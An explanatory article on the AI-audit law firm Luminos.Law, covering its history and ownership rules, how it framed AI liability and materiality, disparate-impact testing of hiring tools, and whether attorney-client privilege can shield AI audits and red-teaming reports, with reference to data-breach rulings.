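# Luminos.Law and the case for auditing AI under attorney-client privilege

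## The firm and why it was a law firm

Luminos.Law was a small law firm in Washington, D.C., where lawyers and data scientists worked together to test companies' AI systems for legal risk. The lawyer Andrew Burt and the data scientist Patrick Hall founded it under the name BNH.AI, short for "Burt and Hall". Its services included AI audits, in which people inside or outside a company systematically examine an AI system against stated criteria. The firm also did red teaming, which means trying to make a system produce harmful or unlawful output to find its flaws.

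In a US lawsuit, each side can demand documents and testimony from the other during discovery. An opponent would ask for documents such as a report listing the faults in a company's hiring software. Two rules can protect such material from disclosure. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. The firm's lawyers came to argue that privilege could cover an audit they directed, so that a client could look for harm in its own systems without creating evidence for the other side to use.

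### From BNH.AI to ZwillGen

At the time of the launch, Burt was chief legal officer of Immuta, a data company. He had been a policy adviser to the head of the FBI's Cyber Division, according to the publisher O'Reilly. Hall ran data science products at the machine learning company H2O.ai and taught at George Washington University. Both kept these jobs at first, and Immuta incubated the new firm, VentureBeat reported.

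Sources differ on when the firm started. Burt's *Introducing the ZwillGen Automated AI Governance Package* (2026) dates the founding to 2019, but BigDATAwire's *New Law Firm Tackles AI Liability* (2020) reports that the firm had been running for just over a month, and had a handful of customers, when it launched publicly on March 19, 2020. The firm changed its name from BNH.AI to Luminos.Law sometime between December 19, 2022, when the D.C. Bar still called it BNH.AI, and January 4, 2024, when Burt was writing for Luminos.Law.

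In April 2024 Burt launched a separate software company, LuminosAI. The law firm continued to operate, and Brenda Leong was its managing partner by the end of that year. ZwillGen, a larger Washington firm that specializes in technology and privacy law, acquired it on December 31, 2024, as Andrews reported in *ZwillGen acquires AI law firm Luminos.Law*, and announced the deal on January 8 (ZwillGen, 2025). Neither firm disclosed the price. ZwillGen took on Luminos.Law's lawyers, data scientists, working methods and technology, and made Leong head of a new AI Division. ZwillGen's founder, Marc Zwillinger, told Andrews that his firm had not been able to do testing before.

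The sale did not include LuminosAI, but the company has kept close ties to the buyer, ZwillGen. In July 2025 the two companies launched the ZwillGen Law Library, which automates risk assessments based on the AI Division's experience. In March 2026 they added a package of AI policies, vendor screening and incident response plans, which ZwillGen's attorneys write and LuminosAI's software implements. A ZwillGen affiliate is also an investor in LuminosAI, as ZwillGen (2026) disclosed at the end of the second announcement, so neither company is impartial about the other.

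### The founders' reasons

At the launch, Burt told VentureBeat that "traditional legal expertise on its own is not sufficient" and that managing the risks of AI needed legal and technical knowledge "commingled". He spoke to BigDATAwire of "fusing" the two. He made the same case in August 2021, telling Vanian, for *Why this law firm only works on artificial intelligence* (2021), that the gap between the professions was "really, really wide". He recalled Hall once explaining that lawyers feel they have accomplished something when they sit in a room and talk, while data scientists feel they have wasted their time when they attend a meeting where nobody writes code.

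All this is plausible, but it is an argument for a mixed team, which can also work in a software company or a consultancy. The team needs to be in a law firm only if the client needs legal advice at the end of the work.

In the podcast *Law and AI*, with Paul Starrett, Hall recalled that at H2O.ai, and before that at the statistics company SAS, whenever a team tried to build something consequential about customers or patients, somebody would ask whether it was legal, often in the last phase of development. In many cases the product was lawful, but nobody could answer the question, and the doubt made the whole project riskier and people nervous. A data scientist cannot settle that doubt for a client. Hall was careful to tell listeners that he was not an attorney, and Starrett, who is a lawyer, replied that practicing law without a license is a crime.

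In a podcast by Lorica, *Identifying and mitigating liabilities and risks associated with AI* (June 2020), Burt also discussed the legal profession's long history of managing risk and why a law firm was the right vehicle. He had complained to VentureBeat that people talk about AI as if the law were starting from zero, and cited SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk, as a counterexample. SR 11-7 shows that older rules apply to AI, but it is weaker support for law firms in particular, since bank regulators wrote it.

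Privilege does not come up in either of the two launch interviews, but the worry behind it predates the launch. In December 2019, The Next Web (2019) quoted a *Harvard Business Review* article in which Burt warned that transparency about AI has drawbacks, which companies should weigh when deciding who may see information about a model. By January 2024, the firm was advertising privilege. In *How to Red Team Generative AI* (2024), a post now on the site of ZwillGen, which bought the firm, Burt wrote that the firm's lawyers and data scientists could draft the legal analysis, run the tests, "and do so under legal privilege".

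Three of the firm's lawyers, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, made the fullest version of the argument later in 2024, in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*. Red teaming, done properly, leaves a long paper trail, and an opponent may use it to argue that the company knew of a flaw and did too little. A company that fears this has a reason not to write things down. Privilege, they argue, would likely apply where counsel directs the testing in order to give legal advice, although no court had yet ruled on the point. They think the clearest path is for outside counsel to perform the tests itself, a service their own firm sold.

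Of the four reasons, privilege best explains why the business had to involve lawyers, but there is much less evidence that it motivated the founders in 2020.

### A data scientist as partner

American bar rules have traditionally barred lawyers from sharing fees or ownership with non-lawyers, to protect lawyers' independent judgment. Washington, D.C., made an exception in 1991. Burt told VentureBeat that Rule 5.4(b) made the city "the only place in the country" where lawyers and non-lawyers could run a law firm together. The rule let Hall, a non-lawyer, be a partner.

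The exception is narrow. Under the current text of the D.C. Bar's *Rule 5.4*, the non-lawyer must be an individual whose professional services help the firm provide legal services to clients. Four further conditions apply:

- The firm has providing legal services to clients as its sole purpose.
- Everyone with a financial interest or managerial authority undertakes to follow the Rules of Professional Conduct, the code that binds lawyers.
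- The lawyers who own or manage the firm take responsibility for the non-lawyers as if these were lawyers too.
- The firm sets out these conditions in writing.

According to the official comments, the aim is to let other professionals work with lawyers "without being relegated to the role of an employee". Their examples are economists working with antitrust lawyers and accountants working with tax lawyers. A data scientist working with lawyers who advise on AI is a similar case.

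A conventional law firm in any state could have employed Hall to test models. As noted in the same comments, lawyers had long employed people from other disciplines without breaking any rule. Washington's rule also allowed him to own a share of the firm and help run it. Soysal, Mason and Carroll (2026), in *What You Need to Know About Proposed Changes to Rules*, defend the exception as a way for firms to attract and keep talented people who are not lawyers.

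Burt's "only place in the country" was correct when he said it, and Washington Lawyer (2020), the D.C. Bar's magazine, wrote the same that May. But Arizona abolished its version of Rule 5.4 from January 1, 2021, and began licensing firms with non-lawyer owners. At the end of 2024, 114 held active licenses, according to the Arizona ABS Committee's *ABS Committee Annual Report to Supreme Court for 2024* (2025). Utah opened a supervised pilot whose participants include businesses with non-lawyer ownership and investment, as the Utah Supreme Court noted. The pilot is authorized until August 2027, according to the Utah State Bar's *Utah Legal Services Innovation Office*. Leong was therefore out of date in December 2022 when she told Murph, for *BNH.AI Experts Seek to Demystify AI Vulnerabilities & Risks in Upcoming CLE* (2022), that the District was still the only US jurisdiction to allow co-equal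 ownership.

Since January 2026, Puerto Rico has let non-lawyers own up to 49% of a law office, but they may not provide services to it, which would have ruled out Hall's role. In October 2025, California passed a law against sharing contingent fees with firms that have non-lawyer partners, including those in Washington and Arizona. The ban matters more to firms that sue for a share of the damages than to one that advises companies.

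### The alternative of a consultancy

Companies that want an audit can also hire a specialist consultancy. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil founded one of the best known, ORCAA, which audited the hiring-software company HireVue. Law firms and consultancies differ in what the law lets them do.

| | Law firm under D.C. Rule 5.4(b) | Audit consultancy such as ORCAA |
|---|---|---|
| May it give legal advice? | Yes, through its lawyers | No |
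| Who may own it? | Lawyers, and non-lawyers who work in the practice | Anyone |
| Can it sell shares to outside investors? | No | Yes |
| What duties bind the tester? | The lawyers' professional rules, if the tester is a partner | The contract and the general law |

The last row is less clear-cut in practice, because a law firm can hire a consultancy. Rule 5.3, reprinted in the District of Columbia Court of Appeals' *Notice* (2026), then requires the lawyer to make reasonable efforts to see that the consultant's conduct fits the lawyer's professional duties. But supervision is stricter for a non-lawyer partner, such as Hall, than for an employee or contractor. Lawyers in a mixed firm are responsible for a non-lawyer partner's misconduct if they knew or reasonably should have known of it, but for misconduct by an assistant or contractor under their direct supervision only if they actually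 knew of it.

Clients of a consultancy that has no lawyers can also obtain privilege for its work. Eichen and colleagues acknowledge that courts have extended privilege to a third party's work where the lawyer needed it to understand technical matters. They advise that outside counsel should retain the testers, an attorney should direct them, and the engagement letter should state that the work is to assist in giving legal advice. A company could get ORCAA's testing on those terms through its usual law firm. Luminos.Law's advantages over that arrangement were convenience and a somewhat stronger position in court, since the same firm ran the tests and gave the advice.

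### Outside money and the spin-off

The restriction on outside investment, in the third row of the table, caused the firm the most trouble. Gerzhoy and Ravi (2022) write in *How ABA Opinion Shifts Alternative Biz Structure Landscape* that a law firm that wants to invest in technology to automate its practice can either borrow from a bank or raise the money from its partners. The D.C. exception does not help, because the comments to the rule expressly exclude corporations, investment banks and other investors from any share in a firm's profits. Immuta could therefore incubate BNH.AI but could not own any part of it.

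By 2024 Luminos.Law had built software for its own audits and had to decide whether to keep it in-house or sell it widely. Burt says clients had more models and uses of AI than experts could assess by hand. In Reuters' *New AI legal risk company Luminos.AI spins off from DC law firm* (2024), he explained that selling the software meant hiring a full development team and raising money from investors, which the professional rules for law firms forbid. So the founders set up LuminosAI as an ordinary company and raised $1.7 million in a first round, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association.

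The requirement that legal services be the firm's "sole purpose" supported the same conclusion, though Burt did not mention it. It bars law firms with non-lawyer owners from selling law-related services on the side, which other law firms may do. In April 2026, the D.C. Bar asked the city's Court of Appeals to relax "sole" to "principal", and the court invited comments until August 12. The proposal would keep the ban on outside investors. Arizona allows such investment, but since March 2026 it has required its licensed firms to devote at least part of their business to people in Arizona, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arizona ABS Law Firms Face New Limits on Out-of-State Business* (2026).

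LuminosAI continued to make the privilege argument. One of its first six products handled legal privilege, and the company markets its Legal Privilege Manager as a way to document AI risks across teams and vendors "at the direction of legal". LuminosAI is a software company, not a law firm, and cannot supply the legal advice on which privilege depends, so its customers must use their own lawyers or hire ZwillGen's.

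### Larger firms

Other law firms now sell similar work on a much larger scale. DLA Piper, which has lawyers in more than 40 countries, described its service in *Legal red teaming* (2024), a white paper by Blair, Buckley and colleagues. Its lawyers question a generative AI system and try to draw out answers that could break consumer protection, privacy, intellectual property or sector-specific law. In the first year, the firm tested several tools for Fortune 100 and 500 companies, including a virtual shopping assistant and chatbots for patients and physicians, according to DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025).

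The follow-up paper supports Hall's complaint that legal questions arrive too late. DLA Piper found that companies often test at the last minute, sometimes because the business side hopes to present the lawyers with a finished product, and that problems found at that stage delay releases and cost more to fix. DLA Piper sells early testing, so it has an interest in that finding, but the finding matches what Hall had seen from the engineers' side.

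DLA Piper has more than 100 lawyers, data scientists, coders and policy specialists working on AI. It works with Scale AI, an outside company, on technical attacks that test a system's security. It is also building AI agents that generate test prompts under attorneys' direction. In its experience, attorneys still find subtle legal problems more efficiently than automated testing does, though they cannot cover as many cases.

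## How the firm defined and measured AI liability

At the launch in March 2020, Burt told BigDATAwire that AI technology had "largely matured" and that the biggest barrier to adopting it would be "the liability it generates". His reason was scale, since companies buy AI systems to make many decisions quickly and a fault in one system can harm many people in the same way. A prejudiced recruiter harms only the applicants he or she sees, whereas a fault in widely used hiring software could affect applicants at every company that uses it. VentureBeat reported that more than 700 companies used HireVue's hiring software by early 2021. Burt expected class actions, in which people with the same complaint sue together, and thought they would end in settlements.

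His evidence that liability was the biggest barrier came from his own career. He told Changelog, a podcast publisher, that he had been "the only lawyer in a room full of data scientists". People bring legal obstacles to the lawyer, so a lawyer in that position will hear a lot about them. Hall told Starrett about a different obstacle, which is that many companies assume machine learning makes money when it "likely does not", because they have no specific use in mind. Liability was a real barrier, but the founders did not show that it was the largest.

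### The categories of liability

Burt sorted the liabilities into fairness, privacy and security. A failure in any of them could expose a company to regulatory action such as fines, to lawsuits, or to reputational damage. He told VentureBeat that interpretability, or how well people can understand a model's workings, applied to all three. A company that cannot interpret its model will struggle to see which liabilities the model creates.

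*Seven Legal Questions for Data Scientists* (O'Reilly, 2021), by Hall and his colleague Ayoub Ouederni, made transparency a separate category and added three more.

| Category | What the company should ask | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Do outcomes or accuracy differ between groups that the law protects? | Alleged discrimination in credit lines |
| Privacy | Does the model comply with privacy rules? | Training data that violates a state privacy law |
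| Security | Does the model meet security standards, and would anyone notice a breach? | An attacker manipulating the model's decisions |
| Agency | Can the system make decisions that nobody authorized? | Automated firing of gig workers |
| Negligence | Is the system safe and reliable? | A self-driving car killing a pedestrian |
| Transparency | Can the company explain how the model reaches a decision? | Hidden data errors in criminal sentencing software |
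| Third parties | Have suppliers dealt with the same questions? | Biases in language tools from outside vendors |

Hall told Starrett that the firm spent most of its time on discrimination in consumer finance and employment, followed by privacy and then security. Many of the problems were mundane. Companies had trained models on data they had no legal basis to use, and Hall thought hackers were more likely to steal a company's training data than to mount an attack specific to machine learning. Clients also often asked about third parties. A large system may contain purchased data, consultants' work and open-source code, and one wrong license or malicious package can cause serious trouble.

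### What counts as an incident

In *What to Do When AI Fails* (O'Reilly, 2020), Burt and Hall defined an AI incident as "any behavior by the model with the potential to cause harm", whether or not anyone expected it. Conventional incident response usually assumes an attacker, but their definition covers both attacks and ordinary wrong predictions, such as an image classifier missing a tumor.

They gave three reasons why AI fails differently from other software:

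- **Decay.** A model learns patterns from past data, and its accuracy falls as the world departs from those patterns, even if the code is perfect. They were writing early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when much historical data had suddenly stopped resembling the present.
- **Complexity.** A system can have millions or billions of parameters that combine thousands of inputs, as Hall and Burt later wrote in *Cyber Defense Magazine*. That makes it hard to find the cause of a fault, or to tell whether an adversary has tampered with the system.
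- **Probabilistic output.** A model makes estimates, so some of its answers will be wrong even when it works as intended. In ordinary software, a wrong answer is usually a bug.

These are differences of degree, and the founders conceded that other large software systems may share them. Decay affects auditing most directly, because a clean result goes out of date. Burt told VentureBeat in 2021 that one-time audits help "only to a point", since data and models change and companies reuse models for secondary purposes.

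The definition is so broad that, by the founders' account, an unmonitored system is practically certain to have incidents. A company cannot treat every wrong prediction as an emergency, so the founders proposed ranking incidents by preparedness and materiality. Preparedness is how far the company has anticipated a harm and limited it in advance. A hospital that checks its tumor classifier's results with blood tests or a radiologist's review is better prepared than one that relies on the classifier alone.

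Burt later put more weight on containment. Gradient Flow's *AI Incident Response*, based partly on a 2024 conversation with him, recommends that companies decide beforehand how to limit the damage from an incident, for example by restoring a backup version or disabling a feature, because finding and fixing the underlying fault can take weeks or months. The article also advises each company to set its own thresholds for an incident. This makes the 2020 definition easier to apply but lets the company decide which harms are too small to count.

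### Materiality

Burt and Hall borrowed materiality from model risk management, the field concerned with how banks test and monitor their models. They defined it as the impact of an error multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a failure would cost a company $5 million and has a 2% chance of happening in a given year:

$5,000,000 × 0.02 = $100,000 a year

A second check on the model's decisions cuts the chance to 0.5%:

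$5,000,000 × 0.005 = $25,000 a year

On these figures the check is worth buying if it costs less than $75,000 a year.

The probabilities are hard to estimate. A failure with a 2% annual chance happens about once in 50 years, so a company cannot determine from its own records whether the true figure is 2% or 0.5%. Multiplying probability by loss also hides the size of the worst case. A certain loss of $100,000 and a 2% chance of losing $5 million have the same materiality, but a small company might survive only the first.

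A more serious problem is that the company counts its own losses rather than those of the people its system harms. If a faulty system wrongly rejects 1,000 people and each loses $5,000, the total harm is $5 million. If ten of them sue and recover their losses, the company pays them $50,000, or 1% of the harm, plus legal costs. Most of the others may never learn that they had a claim. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, warns that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot adequately explain.

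Burt and Hall's definition of impact included threats to health, safety and third parties as well as what a company might have to pay. Their example of high materiality was a patient's death after a missed tumor. But the formula does not require a company to count other people's losses, and a client that consults a law firm about its liability has an obvious reason to start with its own losses.

### SR 11-7 and its replacement

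The founders thought companies should take their tests from existing law where they could. Hall told Starrett that a data scientist can download any new software package for measuring fairness, but regulators will ask, "Why didn't you do the test that the regulations stipulate?"

Hall's favorite framework was SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's guidance to banks, which he called "masterful". Hall and Burt praised it for having banks test models, keep an inventory of them, monitor them in use and subject them to "effective challenge", or critical review by people other than the developers. But they noted that it did not specifically cover attacks on AI or incident response, and that following it took staff and money that smaller companies often lack.

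The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2 and issued jointly with two other bank regulators, replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. It keeps effective challenge, inventories and monitoring, and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against legal violations or unsafe practices. The guidance covers conventional AI models but excludes generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. In July the regulators were still planning a request for information on those systems, according to the consultancy CRA (2026).

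The regulators also define materiality differently from Burt and Hall. Under SR 26-2, materiality depends on a model's purpose and on how much its output matters to the bank's business. The guidance treats complexity, assumptions and data quality separately, as "inherent risk". It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so it is a poor guide to non-financial harms.

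### A hiring tool with a ratio of 0.70

Employment law offers a more specific test. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a hiring tool selects 50 of the men and 35 of the women. The adverse impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often:

35% ÷ 50% = 0.70

The 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures include a four-fifths rule of thumb, under which a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. This tool would have had to select 40 women to reach 0.80. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, the guidelines require an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact to carry out a formal study to show that the procedure is job-related.

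The ratio does not account for the number of applicants. If the tool favored neither group, chance would still produce a gap of 15 or more selections between two groups of 100 about 4% of the time. If it selected ten of 20 men and seven of 20 women, the ratio would again be 0.70, but chance would produce a gap of three or more about 40% of the time.

Even a reliable 0.70 does not prove that the employer broke the law. The law firm Ogletree Deakins distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice falls more harshly on a protected group. Disparate impact can be unlawful without any proof of intent. A claim has three stages, set out in Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape*:

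1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes the disparity. The 0.70 is evidence for this stage.
2. The employer can answer that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the tool penalizes gaps in employment, for instance, the employer would need to show why such gaps matter for the job.
3. The applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact, such as a version of the tool that ignores the gaps and predicts performance just as well.

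### The current federal position

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes how Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, directs the EEOC to eliminate these claims from its enforcement. The agency then stopped investigating them. The Federal Trade Commission gave up such cases in August 2026, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

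On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) went further and declared the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional. The department argued in a press release that the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination. In passages quoted by the law blog Religion Clause (2026), the opinion presumes that employment practices are job-related, so that only "irrational or arbitrary" ones can create disparate-impact liability. On that reading, a ratio of 0.70 would rarely do much to support an applicant's claim.

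The EEOC now plans to rescind the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the agency projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027 in its agenda. The proposal went to the White House for review in October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) stresses that rescission would not abolish disparate-impact liability. Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act, and applicants can still sue. State and local rules also remain, including New York City's bias audit law. The Supreme Court has agreed to review the role of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions dispute, which could affect employment law too, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

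An employer therefore still has reason to calculate the ratio. But measured liability can fall without any improvement in the tool. The employer's risk of federal enforcement has fallen since 2025, while the gap of 15 between the men and women selected has not changed.

### Degradation objectives for generative AI

A chatbot can produce almost any text, so it has no selection rate to compare, and testers can't check every possible answer. Luminos.Law therefore began red teaming with a list of "degradation objectives", which ZwillGen defined in a January 2024 post as "the harms most likely to cause the greatest liability". ZwillGen's *A Guide to Red Teaming GenAI, Part 1* (2024) defines them more broadly as "the most concerning harms the system might cause", and includes harms to the business and its customers.

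Lawyers, data scientists, project managers, procurement staff and the business units that will use the system list the possible harms and rank them by priority. The testers then try to make the system produce each one. Fairness and privacy carry over from 2020. Copyright and consumer deception are more prominent than before; in the Starrett podcast, Hall had set aside intellectual property and deceptive practices as issues common to all technology.

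In one of the guide's more concrete examples, a company tells users that its chatbot does not know where they are. A tester who has not disclosed a location then asks for directions to the nearest McDonald's. If the chatbot gives correct directions, the company may have violated privacy rules and contradicted its public statements. The guide also recommends comparing marketing claims with how the system behaves, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against deception.

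The method makes an impossible task manageable, but whoever writes the list decides what the testers look for. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 report based on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, examines whose interests red teaming protects and who defines problematic behavior. In ZwillGen's guide, everyone who chooses the objectives works for the company or advises it. The guide describes customers as people the system might harm but gives them no say in the list.

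### Lawful harm

Rumman Chowdhury, then chief executive of the audit start-up Parity, made a broader objection in VentureBeat's 2021 article on algorithm audits. "You can absolutely do something legal that everyone thinks is terrible," she said. She was talking about audits in general, not BNH.AI, and argued that they should also cover ethical use and effects on society.

Part of her point, reputational risk, fits Burt's scheme, because he had counted reputational harm as a cost from the start. ZwillGen's guide also includes harms with no direct connection to the law, though partly because they can attract regulators' attention and later lead to legal penalties. A harm that is lawful, goes unnoticed and costs the company nothing would still rank low on the list.

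Burt came closest to answering this in 2024, when he described LuminosAI's bias calculator to IAPP. He said that legal thresholds are "not the ceiling, it's the floor," and that companies should at least test against them and can then add methods from current research. That order is sensible, but it makes only the legal test obligatory. If the company with the hiring tool adjusts it to select 40 women instead of 35, it reaches the four-fifths threshold and can stop there, even though it still selects ten fewer women than men and has not checked whether the tool is rejecting women who could do the job.

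## Whether privilege protects an AI audit

A privileged audit is one that lawyers direct in order to give legal advice, and whose communications the company intends to withhold from discovery. Luminos.Law's argument for such audits has five steps:

1. Good testing leaves a written record.
2. An opponent in court can use the record to show that the company knew of a flaw.
3. Fear of this discourages companies from testing, or from writing down what they find.
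4. Privilege removes the fear.
5. Companies therefore find and fix more harm.

Burt and Hall raised the idea in one sentence of *What to Do When AI Fails*, their 2020 article for O'Reilly. They gave the "AI transparency paradox", in which all data creates new risks, as a reason for data scientists to work with lawyers and under privilege, and added that privilege was already central to how companies respond to ordinary security incidents. Eichen and colleagues made the full argument four years later.

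Some steps in the argument are empirical. Burt's own advice supports the claim about records. "Document, document, document," he wrote in the January 2024 post on ZwillGen's site, explaining that a red team without standard records struggles to understand its results or explain them to engineers. Neither the 2020 article nor the 2024 one offers data on whether fear deters testing, or on whether companies with privilege fix more. Burt's 2019 remarks on privilege had led The Next Web to predict that companies under pressure to open up their AI would "simply lawyer up".

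The law determines what an opponent can obtain and whether privilege covers an audit. Removing a company's fear also depends on the law, because the company will relax only if its lawyers can predict what a judge will do. The Supreme Court warned in *Upjohn* (1981) that an uncertain privilege "is little better than no privilege at all". Kavanaugh quoted that warning in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc* (2014), when he was a judge on the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

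### Why work-product protection is a poor fit

A company can try to withhold an audit report under attorney-client privilege, work-product protection or both. Either way, it has to prove that the protection applies, as Boasberg (2021) explained in *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC*. Attorney-client privilege is stronger because it is absolute, whereas an opponent with sufficient need can overcome work-product protection.

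Work-product protection also applies only when a lawsuit is expected. In *In re Capital One*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia (2020) applied a test that requires litigation to be a real likelihood, usually after an event that could lead to a claim. A company that tests a hiring tool before releasing it has had no such event. Most audits would therefore depend on attorney-client privilege, the protection that Eichen and colleagues discuss.

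### Legal or business purpose

Privilege covers requests for legal advice but not business advice, and an audit usually serves both purposes. According to Eichen and colleagues, most courts ask which purpose was dominant. They think the claim to privilege is strongest when the testers look for violations of particular laws. A lawyer might compare a system's output with copyrighted text or check a hiring tool for bias against legally protected groups. The claim is weakest for general performance testing, and routinely involving lawyers in such testing may even reduce the chance of privilege.

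The D.C. Circuit's test is easier to meet. Harry Barko accused his former employer, the defense contractor KBR, of inflating costs and accepting kickbacks on military contracts in wartime Iraq, and asked for the files of its internal investigation. The trial judge ordered KBR to hand them over, reasoning that the company had investigated to comply with defense regulations and its own policy, not to get legal advice. The appeals court overturned the order. Kavanaugh wrote that looking for the one primary purpose of a communication can be "an inherently impossible task", and that it is enough if legal advice was "one of the significant purposes". This test applies even when a regulation requires the investigation.

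Under this test, an employer could admit that it also wanted to know whether its hiring tool worked well and still claim privilege. An audit required by statute could also qualify, except for any results the employer has to publish.

### Data scientists as interpreters

Lawyers can't test a model without help, so it matters whether privilege covers the people who help them. The leading case concerned Kovel, a former tax agent who worked for a tax law firm. He refused to answer a grand jury's questions about a client, and the trial judge sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt because he thought a non-lawyer could never claim privilege. In *United States v. Kovel*, Friendly (1961) set the sentence aside and sent the case back for more evidence. He reasoned that accounting is a foreign language to many lawyers, and that an accountant who helps a lawyer understand the client is like an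 interpreter. The comparison applies at least as well to experts in machine learning.

But Friendly set a limit directly relevant to a firm like Luminos.Law. Lawyers can't create privilege "simply by placing accountants, scientists or investigators on their payrolls". If the client wants the expert's advice rather than the lawyer's, the privilege doesn't apply.

Hall's partnership in the firm therefore did not make his work privileged. Many clients presumably wanted both legal and technical advice. If a client asked whether its hiring tool exposed it to a discrimination claim, and the lawyers needed Hall's tests to answer, the tests would probably be privileged. But if the client wanted to know how to retrain the model, it was asking for a data scientist's advice, which would not be privileged just because he worked at a law firm.

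### Three data breaches

Courts have considered very similar arrangements after data breaches, when a company's lawyers hire security experts to find out what happened. In *In re Target* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let the retailer Target withhold most of the disputed material that the judge reviewed. But the bank Capital One had to produce its experts' report, as did the law firm Clark Hill when its client Guo Wengui sued it after a cyberattack.

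| | Target | Capital One | Clark Hill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigated for the lawyers? | An internal task force and a team from Verizon | Mandiant, a security firm already under contract to the bank | Duff & Phelps, a consultancy |
| Was there a separate business investigation? | Yes, including one by a different Verizon team | Only a short internal report | The firm said so, but the judge found little evidence of it |
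| Who saw the results? | No sign of wide sharing outside the legal work | The board, regulators, the auditor and dozens of employees | Lawyers, some of the firm's leaders and IT staff, and the FBI |

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia denied work-product protection to a report that Mandiant wrote for Capital One. Four days after hiring the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, the bank signed a letter with the firm under which Mandiant would work at the lawyers' direction and deliver its report to them. But the letter described the same services as Mandiant's existing contract with the bank, and the court concluded that the bank had not shown that Mandiant would have written a different report without the lawyers. The bank had also paid for some of the work from its cybersecurity budget and later relabeled the payments as legal expenses. The ruling covers only work-product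 protection, so it does not settle whether attorney-client privilege could have protected the report.

Clark Hill lost on both. Its lawyers had hired Duff & Phelps "for the sole purpose" of helping them give legal advice, according to the engagement letter. Boasberg applied the D.C. Circuit's generous test of purpose but still decided, based on what the consultants did, that the firm had wanted their expertise in cybersecurity. The report contained pages of recommendations for tightening security, and the firm had used it to manage the incident.

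These rulings expose a weakness in the last step of Luminos.Law's argument. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota protected the task force's emails partly because its work "was focused not on remediation of the breach" but on informing the lawyers. Boasberg counted remediation advice against Clark Hill. An audit is supposed to lead to repairs, but the more repair instructions a report contains, the harder it is to present as legal advice. The lawyers can assess the legal risk in one document and the engineers can plan the repairs in another, but the engineers' document is then likely to be discoverable.

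A bias audit still has one advantage over breach investigations when a company claims privilege. A hacked company needs to know how the attackers got in, whether or not anyone sues. But the four-fifths threshold comes from employment law, so when an audit compares a hiring tool's results with it, a lawyer can more easily explain that the company wanted the comparison for legal advice.

### Losing the privilege

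A company can also lose privilege that it once had. Waiver may follow if it shows the material to outsiders who do not share its legal interest, including regulators, or circulates it too widely among its own staff. Eichen and colleagues warn that disclosing part of a report, or just a summary, can expose the rest. Courts consider three things in deciding whether fairness requires that:

- whether the company disclosed the material to gain an advantage;
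- whether it revealed the favorable parts and held back the others;
- how much detail it gave away.

A company can't count on keeping an audit secret if it also takes public credit for it. If an employer advertises that lawyers tested its hiring tool and found no unlawful bias, an applicant who sues can argue that the employer shouldn't be allowed to rely on the audit while hiding its contents. A judge may then order the employer to produce the whole report. The employer would have been safer saying nothing about the audit, even if its claim was true.

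Clark Hill's opponent argued that the firm had waived privilege by giving its report to the FBI. Boasberg did not decide the point because he had already found that the report was not privileged.

### The recommended procedure

The procedure that Eichen and colleagues recommend follows from these rules:

1. **Hire outside counsel.** Ideally the outside lawyers run the tests themselves. Otherwise they hire the testers, direct them closely and record how they relied on the findings.
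2. **Separate legal testing from business testing.** Different teams do the two jobs, and any outside vendor on the legal side is not the one that does the business testing.
3. **Put the legal purpose in writing.** The engagement letter describes the work as help with legal advice, and the reports connect each finding to a possible legal consequence.
4. **Restrict circulation.** The company lists the people who may see the results, keeps the group small and tells them not to pass anything on.
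5. **Disclose as little as possible.** If the company has to tell outsiders something, it leaves out specific findings and conclusions.

Separating the teams looks like the most important step. Capital One and Clark Hill both had suitable letters and lost, while Target had a real second investigation. Separation is also expensive, because the company may pay two teams to test the same system. Outside counsel is less essential, at least in Washington, where Kavanaugh held that privilege is no weaker for a company's own lawyers, but Eichen and colleagues say courts are more likely to recognize it for outside firms. They offer "no guarantees" even to a company that takes every step.

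### The hiring tool in court

Suppose an employer follows this procedure with the hiring tool that selected 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women. Its outside lawyers have data scientists test the tool. The data scientists find the adverse impact ratio of 0.70. They also find that the tool penalizes gaps in employment, and that a version without the penalty predicts performance just as well. The lawyers send the employer a confidential memo about its chances in court. Later, a woman whom the tool rejected sues.

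She asks for the memo, and the employer claims privilege. The judge may read the memo in private before ruling, as the judges did in the Target and Clark Hill cases. If the employer followed the procedure, it has a good chance of withholding the memo and the data scientists' report.

She then asks for the hiring records. The employer created them in the course of business, and giving copies to its lawyers did not make them privileged. They show who applied and whom the tool selected, so her own expert can calculate the same ratio.

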